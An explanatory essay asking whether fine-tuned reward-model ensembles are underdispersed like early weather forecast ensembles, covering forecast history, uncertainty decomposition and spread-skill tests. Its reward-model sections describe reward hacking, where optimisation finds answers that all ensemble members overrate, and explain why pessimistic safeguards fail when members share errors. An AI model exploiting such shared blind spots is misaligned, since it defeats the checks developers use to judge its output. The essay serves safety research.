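# Are fine-tuned language model ensembles underdispersed, as early weather forecast ensembles were?

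## What an ensemble's spread is meant to show

An ensemble is a set of models or forecasts, called members, that all answer the same question. People build ensembles because the average of the members is usually a better answer than a typical member gives, and because how much the members differ gives some indication of how far to trust that average. The common measure of this difference is the spread, which is the standard deviation of the members' predictions around their mean. Weather centres have run ensembles operationally since 1992, and machine learning researchers now build them from large language models.

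An ensemble is underdispersed when its members repeatedly agree closely but are far off, so its spread is too small for its errors. Early weather forecast ensembles had this problem. Language model ensembles may have it for a different reason, since their members usually start as copies of one model and may all share that model's mistakes.

### Why one answer is not enough

A single weather forecast gives a wind speed for Thursday but does not show how wrong it may be. The average error of past forecasts helps only a little, because the atmosphere is nonlinear and how fast a small error in the starting conditions grows depends on the state of the atmosphere that day. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, a history of the ensemble at the European weather centre, points out that single forecasts are useful on average out to about two weeks, but that some fail much sooner.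 His example is the storm of October 1987, which struck southern England after forecasters had failed to predict it.

The Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes had concluded that no forecast is complete without a forecast of its own skill. Palmer thought this did not go far enough, because a forecast of a fairly calm day with a note that the error might be large would not have warned anyone of hurricane-force gusts. People needed to see the storm as a possible outcome.

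To make an ensemble, a forecaster runs the model many times, slightly changing the starting conditions or the model itself to represent uncertainty about them. If the runs stay close together, the forecast deserves some confidence. If they diverge, the share of runs containing a storm estimates the storm's probability. According to Buizza and Richardson (2017), in *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*, events that an ensemble predicts with 80% probability should happen 80% of the time, and its average spread should equal the average error of its mean. Both conditions apply to averages over many forecasts, such as a season's worth.

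The reward models that developers use to judge the output of language models have the same gap. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how well people would like the answer. That number looks equally precise whether the answer resembles thousands in the training data or none. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several candidate answers and to train language models by reinforcement learning. Both uses search for high scores, so they tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimization. A trustworthy warning that a particular score is a guess would be very useful here.

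### Building an ensemble of language models

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which is long and expensive. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers, often billions of them) until the model predicts missing or upcoming words well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training from those weights on a much smaller set of examples of one task.

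Ordinary fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the weights each time. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to add to them. For a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the correction is a scaled product *BA*, in which *B* has *d* rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) used *r* = 8 and trained 6 million parameters on top of a model with 13 billion. The model takes up 25 GB on disk and each correction 30 MB.

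To make a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fine-tune it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Training usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer *y* to answer *y′* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because only the difference between scores matters, two reward models could give the same probabilities for every comparison even if one scored every answer to a prompt two points higher than the other. That gap would look like disagreement, so the spread of raw scores is hard to interpret without some step to limit such gaps. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty that pulls the scores in each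 pair towards a sum of zero.

Pretraining takes most of the compute, so most people who want several reward models pretrain once and fine-tune several times, which gives a fine-tune ensemble. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, started every member from the same pretrained model, gave each a different random last layer, and fine-tuned each whole network on its own random half of the human comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five members on identical data, so only the random last layer and the order of the examples differed.

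A LoRA ensemble needs fewer computing resources than an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models because its members share the same frozen weights and each learns only a small correction. At the start of training *B* is zero, so every member is identical to the pretrained model, and any spread must develop during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues recognized that a common starting point might reduce diversity. Their ensembles still usually beat a single LoRA model in both accuracy and calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often the model is right), so the members do differ usefully, but this doesn't show whether they differ enough. Some ensembles share even more. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) are ten small output layers on a single copy of Google's Gemma 2B, with 20,480 trainable numbers in total.

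In a pretrain ensemble, the pretraining runs are separate too. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, using a different random seed for each, and then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Five reward models from one pretraining run form a fine-tune ensemble, and five from different runs form a pretrain ensemble, so the two kinds can be compared with everything else held equal. The members of a pretrain ensemble still share an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of human preferences.

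### Chance and missing knowledge

Uncertainty due to chance in the world is called aleatoric, and uncertainty due to missing knowledge is called epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both questions. A dictionary settles the second (it means head), but no amount of reading helps predict the coin toss.

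Human preferences are noisy. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among annotators at 60–75%, so when a reward model gives one answer a 70% probability of being preferred, that probability may be exactly right. A reward model can also be uncertain for a separate reason, which is that it may have been trained on too few similar comparisons to learn what people want.

Ensemble disagreement should capture the missing knowledge. As *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating the two kinds separately, has it, each member estimates the chance, and the diversity among members describes what the ensemble does not know. Take an ensemble in which every member gives answer A a 50% probability of winning. Take another in which half the members are certain of A and the other half certain of B. The pooled prediction is 50% in both. Entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty,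 tells them apart through a simple identity:

entropy of the pooled prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

This equation becomes 1 = 1 + 0 for the first ensemble and 1 = 0 + 1 for the second. A second opinion or more data might reduce the second ensemble's uncertainty. If the first ensemble's members are right, the outcome they are predicting is as random as a coin flip.

That last condition matters a lot because members can be wrong in the same way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide missing knowledge into doubt about which model within a chosen family fits best and doubt about whether the family contains a good model at all. Members drawn from one family can reveal at most the first kind. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make the split exact for language models. They start from the average member's avoidable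 loss, which is its prediction error beyond what chance makes inevitable. Pooling the members removes part of this loss, and that part shows up as disagreement. The pooled prediction still has the rest, which includes every error the members share and which disagreement can't reveal, however carefully it is measured.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, goes further and denies that disagreement tracks missing knowledge. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides the right answer to one type of question, and the available data never covers that type. The answer is missing knowledge, since one observation of that type would reveal it. But networks trained across many draws of the coin all learn to give even odds, so they stop disagreeing. In Young's experiment with a noisy version of the problem, disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats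 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the missing knowledge stayed at 0.368. Young also proves that, for a linear model where many different solutions fit the data perfectly, the scale of the random starting weights determines the spread.

These are toy problems, and real training lies somewhere between the two extremes. In the first, the pooled prediction still gives reasonable odds, but uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is mislabeled as chance. A safeguard based only on disagreement would miss that uncertainty. The networks in this example share no pretrained model, so shared pretraining cannot be the only reason a spread becomes too small.

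The meaning of disagreement also depends on what will be deployed. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) observes that disagreement counts as doubt about the choice of model when the plan is to use a single member. If the pooled ensemble is itself the model, there is no choice left to make, and the same disagreement is part of the pooled prediction's ordinary uncertainty. The safeguards discussed below pool the scores and also treat disagreement as a warning, so they rely on the first interpretation even though no one ever picks a single member.

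### Five scores of about 8

Suppose five reward models score an answer 7.9, 7.95, 8.0, 8.05 and 8.1 on a ten-point scale, and careful human raters give it 5. The models' mean score is 8.0, with a spread of about 0.08. The error of the mean is 3, nearly forty times the spread. Almost all of this error is shared, since every model scores the answer about three points too high. The spread reflects only the individual error, which differs from model to model and is at most a tenth of a point.

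Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar example from a real ensemble. Every reward model in it scored a long-winded reply above average, even though the reply failed to respond to the user.

One such case does not show that an ensemble is underdispersed. In an ideal ensemble, the true score and the members' scores behave like draws from the same distribution, so with five members the true score would be the highest or lowest of the six a third of the time. A three-point miss is far too big to explain that way, but a search through thousands of answers for the worst miss can find a very large one even if the spread is right on average. The same ensemble's spread might be much too wide on most other answers. The raters could also be wrong, or be using the scale differently.

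Underdispersion describes how an ensemble behaves over many cases. If the five models score a thousand answers with a typical spread of 0.5 points, but their mean is typically off by 1.5 points, the ensemble is underdispersed by roughly a factor of three. It would be overdispersed if the two numbers were reversed.

### What relies on the spread

The size of the spread matters most where something acts on it. A pessimistic safeguard is a rule that turns cautious when the members of an ensemble disagree, and it comes in three forms:

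- It can lower the score. Coste and colleagues try two versions: take the lowest score that any member gives, or take the average and subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement.
- It can refuse, by throwing out an answer whose score is too uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, lists several systems that filter in this way.
- It can ask a human. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among the world-models it finds most plausible, and hands the decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better.

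All three need at least one member to be right, or nearly so, when the others are wrong. Coste and colleagues state this condition for the lowest-score rule, which protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one member does not overrate it. Cohen and Hutter assume in their proofs that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. In the example above, the lowest score is 7.9, so a rule that uses it would let the bad answer through.

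Gleave and Irving were the first to suspect that the usual way of building these ensembles undermines the condition. Disagreement among their reward models was only weakly related to error, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best, and they guessed that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. They did not train a pretrain ensemble to test this guess. Their correlation also measures only whether the spread is larger on answers where the error is larger, and a spread could rank the answers perfectly and still be ten times too narrow. So the question is whether, over many cases, the spread of a fine-tune ensemble is smaller than its errors warrant, and whether shared pretraining is the reason.

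## How weather ensembles were found to be too narrow, and why

Forecasters can check a weather ensemble every day by comparing its forecasts with the weather that followed. Almost as soon as the first ensembles were running in 1992, it was clear that the spread between their members at longer range was too small for the size of their errors. All the members of the European ensemble ran the same forecast model, so they shared its faults, and comparing them with each other could not reveal those faults. An ensemble that is too narrow a week ahead can still be too wide a day ahead.

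### Random noise that the model smoothed away

A forecast starts from an analysis, the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasters make it by combining the latest observations with a short earlier forecast. Every analysis is slightly wrong, and the simplest way to vary it between ensemble members is to add small random errors. Tony Hollingsworth tried this in 1979 at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with errors about as large as the estimated error of the analysis.

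Small differences should grow in a chaotic system, but these shrank. Palmer, who later led the team that built ECMWF's ensemble, explains that the noise at each point was unrelated to the noise at neighbouring points, so much of it varied over very short distances. Forecast models smooth out such variations more strongly than the real atmosphere does, and the noise decayed exponentially. *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Källén and colleagues, 2013) includes a similar account by Stefano Tibaldi, who worked at the centre at the time. Tibaldi adds that the random changes had too little in common with real weather patterns to survive. The members of such an ensemble become more alike, so every forecast looks reliable.

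From November 1985, the UK Met Office made its monthly forecasts without artificial noise, using seven runs that started from consecutive analyses 12 hours apart. Palmer wanted at least 30 runs for the medium range (roughly the coming ten days), because smaller ensembles give poor estimates of the probability of extreme events. With 30 runs spaced 12 hours apart, the oldest would start from an analysis about two weeks out of date.

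ECMWF instead used singular vectors, the disturbances that grow fastest in its model over the first two days. The US weather service used bred vectors, disturbances that had already grown in its own recent forecasts. Both methods made the ensemble members move apart, which solved Hollingsworth's problem.

### Why larger disturbances were no cure

ECMWF produced its first ensemble on 24 November 1992 and made the system operational that December. The 33 members differed only in their starting states. One started from the unaltered analysis and the other 32 from altered copies of it.

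According to Palmer, the spread was somewhat too small by day 7 outside the tropics, and already far too small by day 3 in the tropics. The choice of disturbances probably worsened the problem in the tropics. *Scale-dependent verification of ensemble forecasts* (Jung and Leutbecher, 2008) lists the changes ECMWF made to the ensemble, and the first disturbances for the tropics on that list were added around tropical cyclones in January 2002.

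The tempting remedy was to make the starting disturbances bigger until the spread at day 7 was right. Palmer rejected this because the ensemble would then have been too wide in the first days of the forecast. A simplified calculation shows why the two ends of the forecast conflict. Suppose that small differences in the starting state grow by a factor *G*, that the analysis has a typical error *e*, and that the model's own faults add an independent error *M*. If the starting disturbances have a typical size *s*, then

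spread = *sG*

error = √(*e*²*G*² + *M*²)

*M* starts at zero and grows as the model runs. Suppose *e* is 10 metres (forecasters often measure errors in the height of a pressure surface), and by day 7 *G* reaches 4 and *M* reaches 30 metres. The error at day 7 is then √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres. Initial disturbances of 10 metres, the same size as *e*, give a spread of only 40 metres. Disturbances of 12.5 metres give the right spread at day 7, but they make the ensemble about a quarter too wide on day 1, when *M* is still small. Changing *s* rescales the spread at every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), but the error missing from the ensemble starts at zero and grows. Real disturbances stop growing at a constant rate once they are large, but even then no single *s* gives the right spread at every lead time.

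Other centres accepted the compromise that Palmer rejected. The Canadian weather service, whose ensemble became operational in February 1998, gave each member its own analysis, made from observations with random errors added. The service based the size of these random errors on its estimate of each observation's typical error, then multiplied them by 1.8, which more than tripled their variance. Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues, in *Assessment of the status of global ensemble prediction*, explain that the factor was there to increase the spread and make up for model error that the ensemble did not represent well enough.

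The US service took a milder approach and set its starting disturbances somewhat above the estimated error of the analysis. Forecasts for the first few days became slightly worse and later ones improved, which is the trade-off in the calculation above.

### Three ensembles in the summer of 2002

Buizza and colleagues also ran the European, Canadian and US ensembles against one another over three months, from May to July 2002. The three differed in nearly every part of their design:

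| | European | Canadian | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed members in normal use | 50 | 16 | 10 |
| Starting state | Fast-growing disturbances added to one analysis | Disturbed observations, inflated by 1.8 | Disturbances from recent forecasts, slightly enlarged |
| Forecast model | One model, with random changes to its physics since 1998 | Two models, with several versions of their physics | One model, the same for every member |
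| Spread at first | Adequate on average at day 1 | Too large | Too large |
| Spread at long range | Too small, but closest to the error | Too small, but fewest outliers | Too small, and the worst of the three |

The comparison used ten perturbed members from each centre, because the US service produced only ten from each starting time. It covered one quantity, the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), usually between five and six kilometres up. Highs and lows in this height show the large-scale pattern of the weather. The comparison ran from 20 to 80 degrees north, on a grid with points every 2.5 degrees. Buizza and colleagues checked each forecast against the analysis that the same centre later made for that time.

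In all three ensembles the error of the mean grew faster than the spread, except during the first two days of the European ensemble, when the spread grew faster because singular vectors are chosen for rapid growth. The European ensemble had the most realistic growth overall, even though its starting disturbances were on average half the size of those at the other two centres. The Canadian disturbances grew least on the first day because they were purely random and so included patterns that do not grow or that die away. This was a weaker form of the problem that had made Hollingsworth's attempt fail.

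After the first day, spread grew most slowly in the US ensemble, which had the largest shortfall in spread by the end of the forecast. Buizza and colleagues think this was probably because it had no model perturbations, meaning that all its members used the same forecast model. They give the same explanation for why averaging the members helped the US forecasts least beyond day 5.

Buizza and colleagues also counted outliers, the cases in which the analysis fell outside the whole range of the members, and subtracted the number expected by chance. At day 1 the European ensemble had too many outliers, even though its average spread was adequate. The average over a large area can still be adequate when too much spread in one region offsets too little in another, but each outlier counts wherever it occurs. In their maps for 14 May 2002, the European ensemble's starting spread was almost zero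 south of 30 degrees north, and the comparison area extends down to 20 degrees north.

The two checks also give different results for which ensemble was the most reliable. The European ensemble did best when spread was compared with error, and the Canadian one did best on outliers. One possible explanation is that the two Canadian models had different average biases, so their members bracketed the truth more often even though the spread grew too slowly. Another is that the Canadian method sampled the right kind of model error but did not cover all of the models' weaknesses.

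An ensemble's disturbances should match the forecast error in pattern as well as size. Buizza and colleagues measured how well the patterns matched, regardless of the size of either. For forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead, the best combination of US disturbances accounted for about 38% of the error variance over North America and 53% over Europe. The corresponding figures for the other two ensembles were about 25% and 40%. The US ensemble therefore had the best-matched patterns at short range, although it had the greatest shortage of spread at long range. The European ensemble gave the best forecasts on most other measures, which Buizza and colleagues attribute mainly to its better analysis and model, not to how it perturbed them.

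This is good evidence that all three ensembles were too narrow at long range, at least for this quantity in one summer. It is weaker evidence about the causes, because the centres also differed in their analyses, models and resolution. Buizza and colleagues therefore proposed a cleaner experiment, in which one centre would run all three centres' starting disturbances through its own system. The comparison also put the Canadian and European systems at a disadvantage, because it used only ten members from ensembles designed for 16 or 50.

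The results for the first day or two need even more caution. An analysis is an estimate that draws on an earlier forecast from the same centre, so it can share some of the forecast's errors. Checking forecasts against it makes the early errors look very small and can make an ensemble look too wide at short range.

### Error in the starting state and error in the model

Buizza and colleagues write every member of an ensemble in the same form, which makes it easy to see what an ensemble leaves out. In slightly simplified notation, the state of member *j* at time *T* is

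*x*ⱼ(*T*) = *x*ⱼ(0) + ∫₀ᵀ [*P*ⱼ + *A*ⱼ] d*t*

The first term is the starting state. The integral adds up the changes the model makes as it steps forward in time. *A* stands for processes such as the pressure gradient and the Coriolis force. *P* stands for processes the model represents with approximate formulas, such as turbulence and the formation of rain, many of which happen on scales smaller than the model's grid.

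Errors in the starting state can come from gaps in the observations, faulty measurements or the method of combining the observations. Model error comes mostly from the approximations in *P* and from poorly known surface conditions, such as soil moisture and sea surface temperature. Palmer had made such approximations himself when he wrote a formula for the drag that waves above mountains exert on the wind. The formula required several substantial simplifications, including the simplest kind of linear theory for how the waves travel.

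In the first European ensemble, members differed only in *x*ⱼ(0) and shared the same *P* and *A*. If a formula in *P* makes the air a little too dry, it does so in every member. Most of that error cancels in the differences between members, so it adds little to the spread. Adding more members of the same kind does not help, because they would use the same formula.

The five reward models that all scored an answer three points too high shared this kind of error. An ensemble of fine-tuned models looks rather like the first European ensemble, with the pretrained model in place of the forecast model. The parallel is loose because full fine-tuning can change any of the pretrained weights, whereas the European members had to use the same equations throughout.

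ECMWF began to represent model error in October 1998, using a technique known as stochastic physics. It multiplied the changes from *P* by random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5, holding each number constant over a patch of the globe for a few time steps. At first this increased the spread only modestly, by about 6% at day 7 according to Buizza and colleagues, and the ensemble's spread was still growing too slowly four years later. The technique eventually did much more in the tropics, where the shortfall had been worst. Palmer reports that a refined version improved probability forecasts there by about four days, meaning that a forecast became as good as one made four days closer to the date had been.

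The Canadian service went further and used a second model. Its original eight members already had different versions of the physics formulas, and in August 1999 it added eight more that ran a newly developed model. This is the nearest that the early weather ensembles came to a pretrain ensemble. Buizza and colleagues report that the spread then tracked the error better, and that the true value fell more evenly among the sorted members. The number of members doubled at the same time, so the second model may not explain all of the improvement. Even with two models, the spread of the Canadian ensemble in 2002 still grew more slowly than its error after day 3.

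### Too wide at first and too narrow later

The Canadian and US ensembles of 2002 were too wide at first, had about the right spread around days 2 to 3 and became too narrow after that. Their enlarged starting disturbances partly hid how slowly the spread grew. The usual short account, which calls early ensembles underdispersed, leaves out those first few days of the forecast.

Jung and Leutbecher found the same sequence in the European ensemble in the winter of 2006–07, when it had 50 perturbed members and both kinds of perturbation. For 500 hPa height in the northern mid-latitudes, the spread was too large up to about day 4, matched the error at day 5 and was too small from then on. When they separated the weather patterns by size, they found the excess mainly in patterns the size of ordinary storms, over the North Atlantic and North Pacific. The singular vectors of the time were strongest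 at that size. The later shortage involved both storm-sized patterns and the largest waves in the atmosphere. But for the north-south wind at about 1.5 kilometres, the spread matched the error very well beyond about day 8.

Too much spread at short range blurs warnings of severe storms when the storms are most predictable. But smaller starting disturbances alone would have made the ensemble even narrower in the second week. In November 2007, ECMWF therefore changed the model as well. A revised treatment of convection and less vertical smoothing made the model more active, so differences between members grew faster and ECMWF could cut the starting disturbances by 30%. Jung and Leutbecher compared the old and new versions on 69 cases from the summer of 2007. They found that the early excess spread shrank substantially and that the spread did not become too small in the medium range.

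That change is the reverse of inflation. The Canadian factor of 1.8 made the starting disturbances too large to compensate for spread that grew too slowly afterwards. Once ECMWF had raised the growth rate, it could reduce its own starting disturbances to a more realistic size.

### Weather ensembles since 2016

Ten years later the European ensemble's spread matched its error much better. *The ECMWF Approach to Ensemble Prediction* (Palmer, 2017) compares the spread and error of three ensembles over the whole of 2016, again for 500 hPa height in the northern extratropics. Spread and error were close for ECMWF, but error exceeded spread for the UK and US ensembles. Palmer described underdispersion as the main problem with ensemble prediction "to the present day". A further test suggests that the ECMWF ensemble would also have been strongly underdispersed without its singular vectors. By then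 ECMWF also used starting disturbances from an ensemble of separate analyses, but these did not produce enough spread by themselves.

The US ensemble no longer has the gap that Buizza and colleagues identified. *GEFSv13 updates* (Fu and Barton, 2025) lists two kinds of random model perturbation in the version that has run since September 2020. The next planned version adds two more for the atmosphere and also perturbs soil moisture, the ocean and sea ice.

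Whether ECMWF's ensemble is too narrow now depends on the quantity measured. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report a very good match between spread and error for 500 hPa height in the northern extratropics in the winter of 2024–25. For temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 kilometres up, the ensemble was underdispersed, more so than in previous years. In the storm tracks, the paths that most mid-latitude storms follow, the ensemble had been too wide, and an upgrade in November 2024 improved this by 10%.

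The same upgrade replaced the long-used stochastic physics with a scheme that varies the individual formulas. This increased the spread near the ground so much that some members produced rather extreme winds, so ECMWF had to reduce the spread again. The next version, described in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, has a revised scheme to reduce the excess in 10-metre winds and went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

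The ensemble's forecasts of tropical cyclone positions have also gone from underdispersed to overdispersed, according to ECMWF's advisory committee, whose assessment Haiden and Chevallier include in *Forecast performance 2025*. Haiden and colleagues describe both errors as slight.

Weather ensembles may still be too narrow for extreme rain. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) examines two storms, in June 2018 and June 2021, using the spread-skill ratio, which is the spread divided by the error of the ensemble mean. The ratio should average 1, and a lower value means underdispersion. Most of the forecasting methods it compares scored below 1, and it describes ECMWF's own perturbations as underdispersed. These results are weak evidence about the ensemble in general, because the two storms were picked for their severity.

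The early excess is still visible over many ordinary forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) reports an average over six variables of 1.24 for ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead, and just above 1 at longer range.

Neural networks trained on past weather now produce ensembles too. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes one that is too narrow from about one to eight days ahead, whereas Google DeepMind's GenCast is mostly too wide. The paper suggests that the likely reason is their different training objectives.

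*Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) reports spread-skill ratios from 0.62 to 1.42 for three trained AI ensembles ten days ahead. These ratios are for averages over a whole area and can differ greatly from the ratios at single points. The paper also makes ensembles by randomly altering the weights of existing AI models. These ensembles have about the right spread at single points, but most have far too much spread in the area average, because each altered model is off by nearly the same amount everywhere.

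Almeida and colleagues' ensemble is the most relevant to language models because all its members come from one pretrained network. They started with Aardvark, an AI model that produces a single forecast directly from raw observations. They added random noise to the part that reads the observations and randomly switched off units in the part that steps the weather forward. Then they fine-tuned the network to produce good ensembles. Without any correction afterwards, the spread-skill ratio was 1.03 at day 1, 0.95 at day 5 and 0.93 at day 10. An ensemble built from one pretrained model therefore need not be badly underdispersed.

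How well an ensemble's spread matches its errors depends heavily on the training objective. Almeida and colleagues used a score, where lower is better, that takes the average distance between the members and the true outcome and subtracts half the average distance between the members themselves. When members cluster around a wrong answer, little is subtracted, so the training encourages a spread that fits the errors. Nothing in the training of a typical fine-tuned ensemble rewards its members for disagreeing by the right amount.

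An ensemble can also have a well-sized spread and still be inaccurate. On a score that evaluates the whole predicted distribution, the fine-tuned Aardvark ensemble was 71% worse than ECMWF's at day 1, even though its spread-skill ratio was much closer to 1.

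## How to test whether an ensemble is too narrow

Testing an ensemble requires many past cases, each with the members' predictions and the true outcome. Weather centres collect such cases every day. They compare the average spread with the average error, record where the true outcome falls among the sorted predictions, and check whether wider spreads go with larger errors.

All of these tests compare an ensemble with a perfectly reliable one. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (Roberts and Leutbecher, 2024) describes a perfectly reliable ensemble as one in which the truth and the members are independent draws from the same probability distribution. If five forecasts from such an ensemble were shuffled together with the outcome, a reader could only guess which of the six was the outcome.

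### The spread-skill ratio

Suppose five forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 degrees, and the day turns out at 19. The mean is 16, so its squared error is 9. The members' squared distances from the mean add up to 10, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 2.5. (Dividing by 4 and not 5 makes up for the fact that the members lie closer to their own mean than to the true centre of the distribution.)

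The result from one day is weak evidence, so the forecaster repeats the calculation for every day of a season or longer and averages the variances and the squared errors separately.

Leutbecher, in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, derives how large the squared error should be. Let the truth and the *M* members be independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance *s*². The truth differs from μ with variance *s*². The mean of the members differs from μ with variance *s*²/*M*, since averaging *M* independent draws divides the variance by *M*. The two differences are independent, so their variances add:

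average squared error of the mean = *s*² + *s*²/*M* = (1 + 1/*M*)*s*²

If five members have an average variance of 2.5, the squared error should therefore average 3. The spread-skill ratio compares this expected value with the error that actually occurred:

ratio = √[(1 + 1/*M*) × average variance / average squared error]

If the squared error averaged 6, the ratio would be √(3/6), or about 0.71, and the ensemble would be underdispersed.

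The corrections for ensemble size matter most when there are only a few members. Dividing by *M* in the variance and leaving out the 1/*M* term would give a perfect ensemble a score of √[(*M* − 1)/(*M* + 1)]. That is 0.98 for 50 members but 0.82 for five, so a perfect ensemble of five reward models would look 18% too narrow. Leutbecher notes that the European ensemble's shortage of spread at long range in the 2002 comparison, which used ten members from each centre, was fairly moderate after allowing for this effect. A real shortage still shows after the correction. For example, *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) applied a corrected ratio to a five-member ensemble from an AI weather model and still found it underdispersed.

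The derivation also assumes that the members have no consistent bias. A forecaster should subtract any known bias first, because otherwise it adds to the error and makes the spread look too small. Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Latent Space*, therefore read a ratio below 1 as a sign of bias or underdispersion, and note that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a perfect forecast. For example, the European ensemble of 2002 had adequate average spread at day 1 but still had too many outliers.

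### Shared and individual error

How far the ratio falls when members share mistakes follows from a simple model. It is a textbook-style calculation and not a measurement of any real ensemble. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance *t*², identical for all members, and an individual part with variance *s*². Both parts average zero over many cases, they are unrelated to each other, and all members are equally good. Averaging the members shrinks the individual part to *s*²/*M* but leaves the shared part untouched, so

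ratio = √[(1 + 1/*M*)*s*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*M*)]

This equals 1 exactly when *t*² = *s*², whatever the number of members. The correlation between two members' errors, *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²), is then 0.5. Errors are correlated even in a perfect ensemble because they are all measured from the same truth. When the truth is unusually low, every member tends to be too high.

| Correlation between members' errors | Ratio with 5 members | Ratio with 50 members | Truth outside all 5 members |
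|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45 | 7.14 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 1.63 | 1.94 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 70% |

The last column also assumes that both parts of the error follow a normal distribution.

Members with unrelated errors make an overdispersed ensemble, so more disagreement is not always better. Adding members does not fix an ensemble that is too narrow. When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, going from five members to 50 reduces the error of the mean by only about 1% and slightly lowers the ratio. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that judge whether statements are true. The models' errors are strongly correlated, and beyond some point adding models cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from difficulties they all share.

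*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines ensembles of five networks that predict a robot's movements and share 89% of their parameters. For predictions one step ahead, the squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied in ensembles trained for the audit, and 174 times in the version that the simulator's developers released. Those figures correspond to very low ratios, about 0.36 and 0.08. In the simple model, a ratio of 0.36 means that the members' errors correlate at 0.9.

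Five independently trained networks were twice as well calibrated 100 steps ahead, but still far too confident. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of the same kind of simulator, also found that independently trained members came closest to the right spread and that no ensemble reached it. These networks are more like several small output layers on one language model than fully fine-tuned copies, but the results for independent training still show that separate training runs do not guarantee enough spread.

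### Where the truth falls among the members

When five ensemble members are sorted, the true value can fall in six places: below all of them, in one of the four gaps between them, or above all of them. In a perfect ensemble each place is equally likely, so the true value should fall outside the members' range in 2 of 6 cases, or 2 of *M* + 1 with *M* members. A rank histogram counts how often the true value falls in each place. *GenCast* (2023) explains how to interpret the histogram's shape. An underdispersed ensemble produces a U shape because the true value falls outside the members' range too often. An overdispersed ensemble produces a dome, and a peak on one side suggests a bias.

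Almeida and colleagues fine-tuned an AI weather ensemble from a single network, and its histogram was nearly flat. Ten days ahead, the truth fell outside the range of the members in 4.6 to 5.2% of cases, depending on the variable, against 4% for a calibrated ensemble. One day ahead, the histogram for 500 hPa height was lopsided, with the truth above every member in 3.6% of cases and below every member in 1.7%. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to forecasts that were slightly too low on average, not to a lack of spread.

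Hamill explained in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a bias that changes from case to case can produce the same U-shaped rank histogram as a lack of spread. For example, if five reward models all overrate long answers and underrate short ones, the truth lands below every member for long answers and above every member for short ones. The histogram is then U-shaped even though the bias averages zero. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because correcting for length would fix this ensemble without adding spread. But it matters much less for a safeguard already in use, since the members agree and are wrong either way.

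A flat histogram can also come from an unreliable ensemble. Suppose the truth falls outside the range of an ensemble's five members in 10% of easy cases, where the spread is too wide, and in 57% of hard cases, where it is too narrow. If half the cases are easy, the truth falls outside the range in about 33% of all cases, as it would with a perfect ensemble. Separate histograms for easy and hard cases would reveal both faults.

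Hamill also showed that the histograms can be flat for single variables but not for combinations of them. For reward models, the equivalent combination is the difference between two answers' scores. That difference could fail the test even if each score passes, so it is best to test whatever quantity the safeguard uses.

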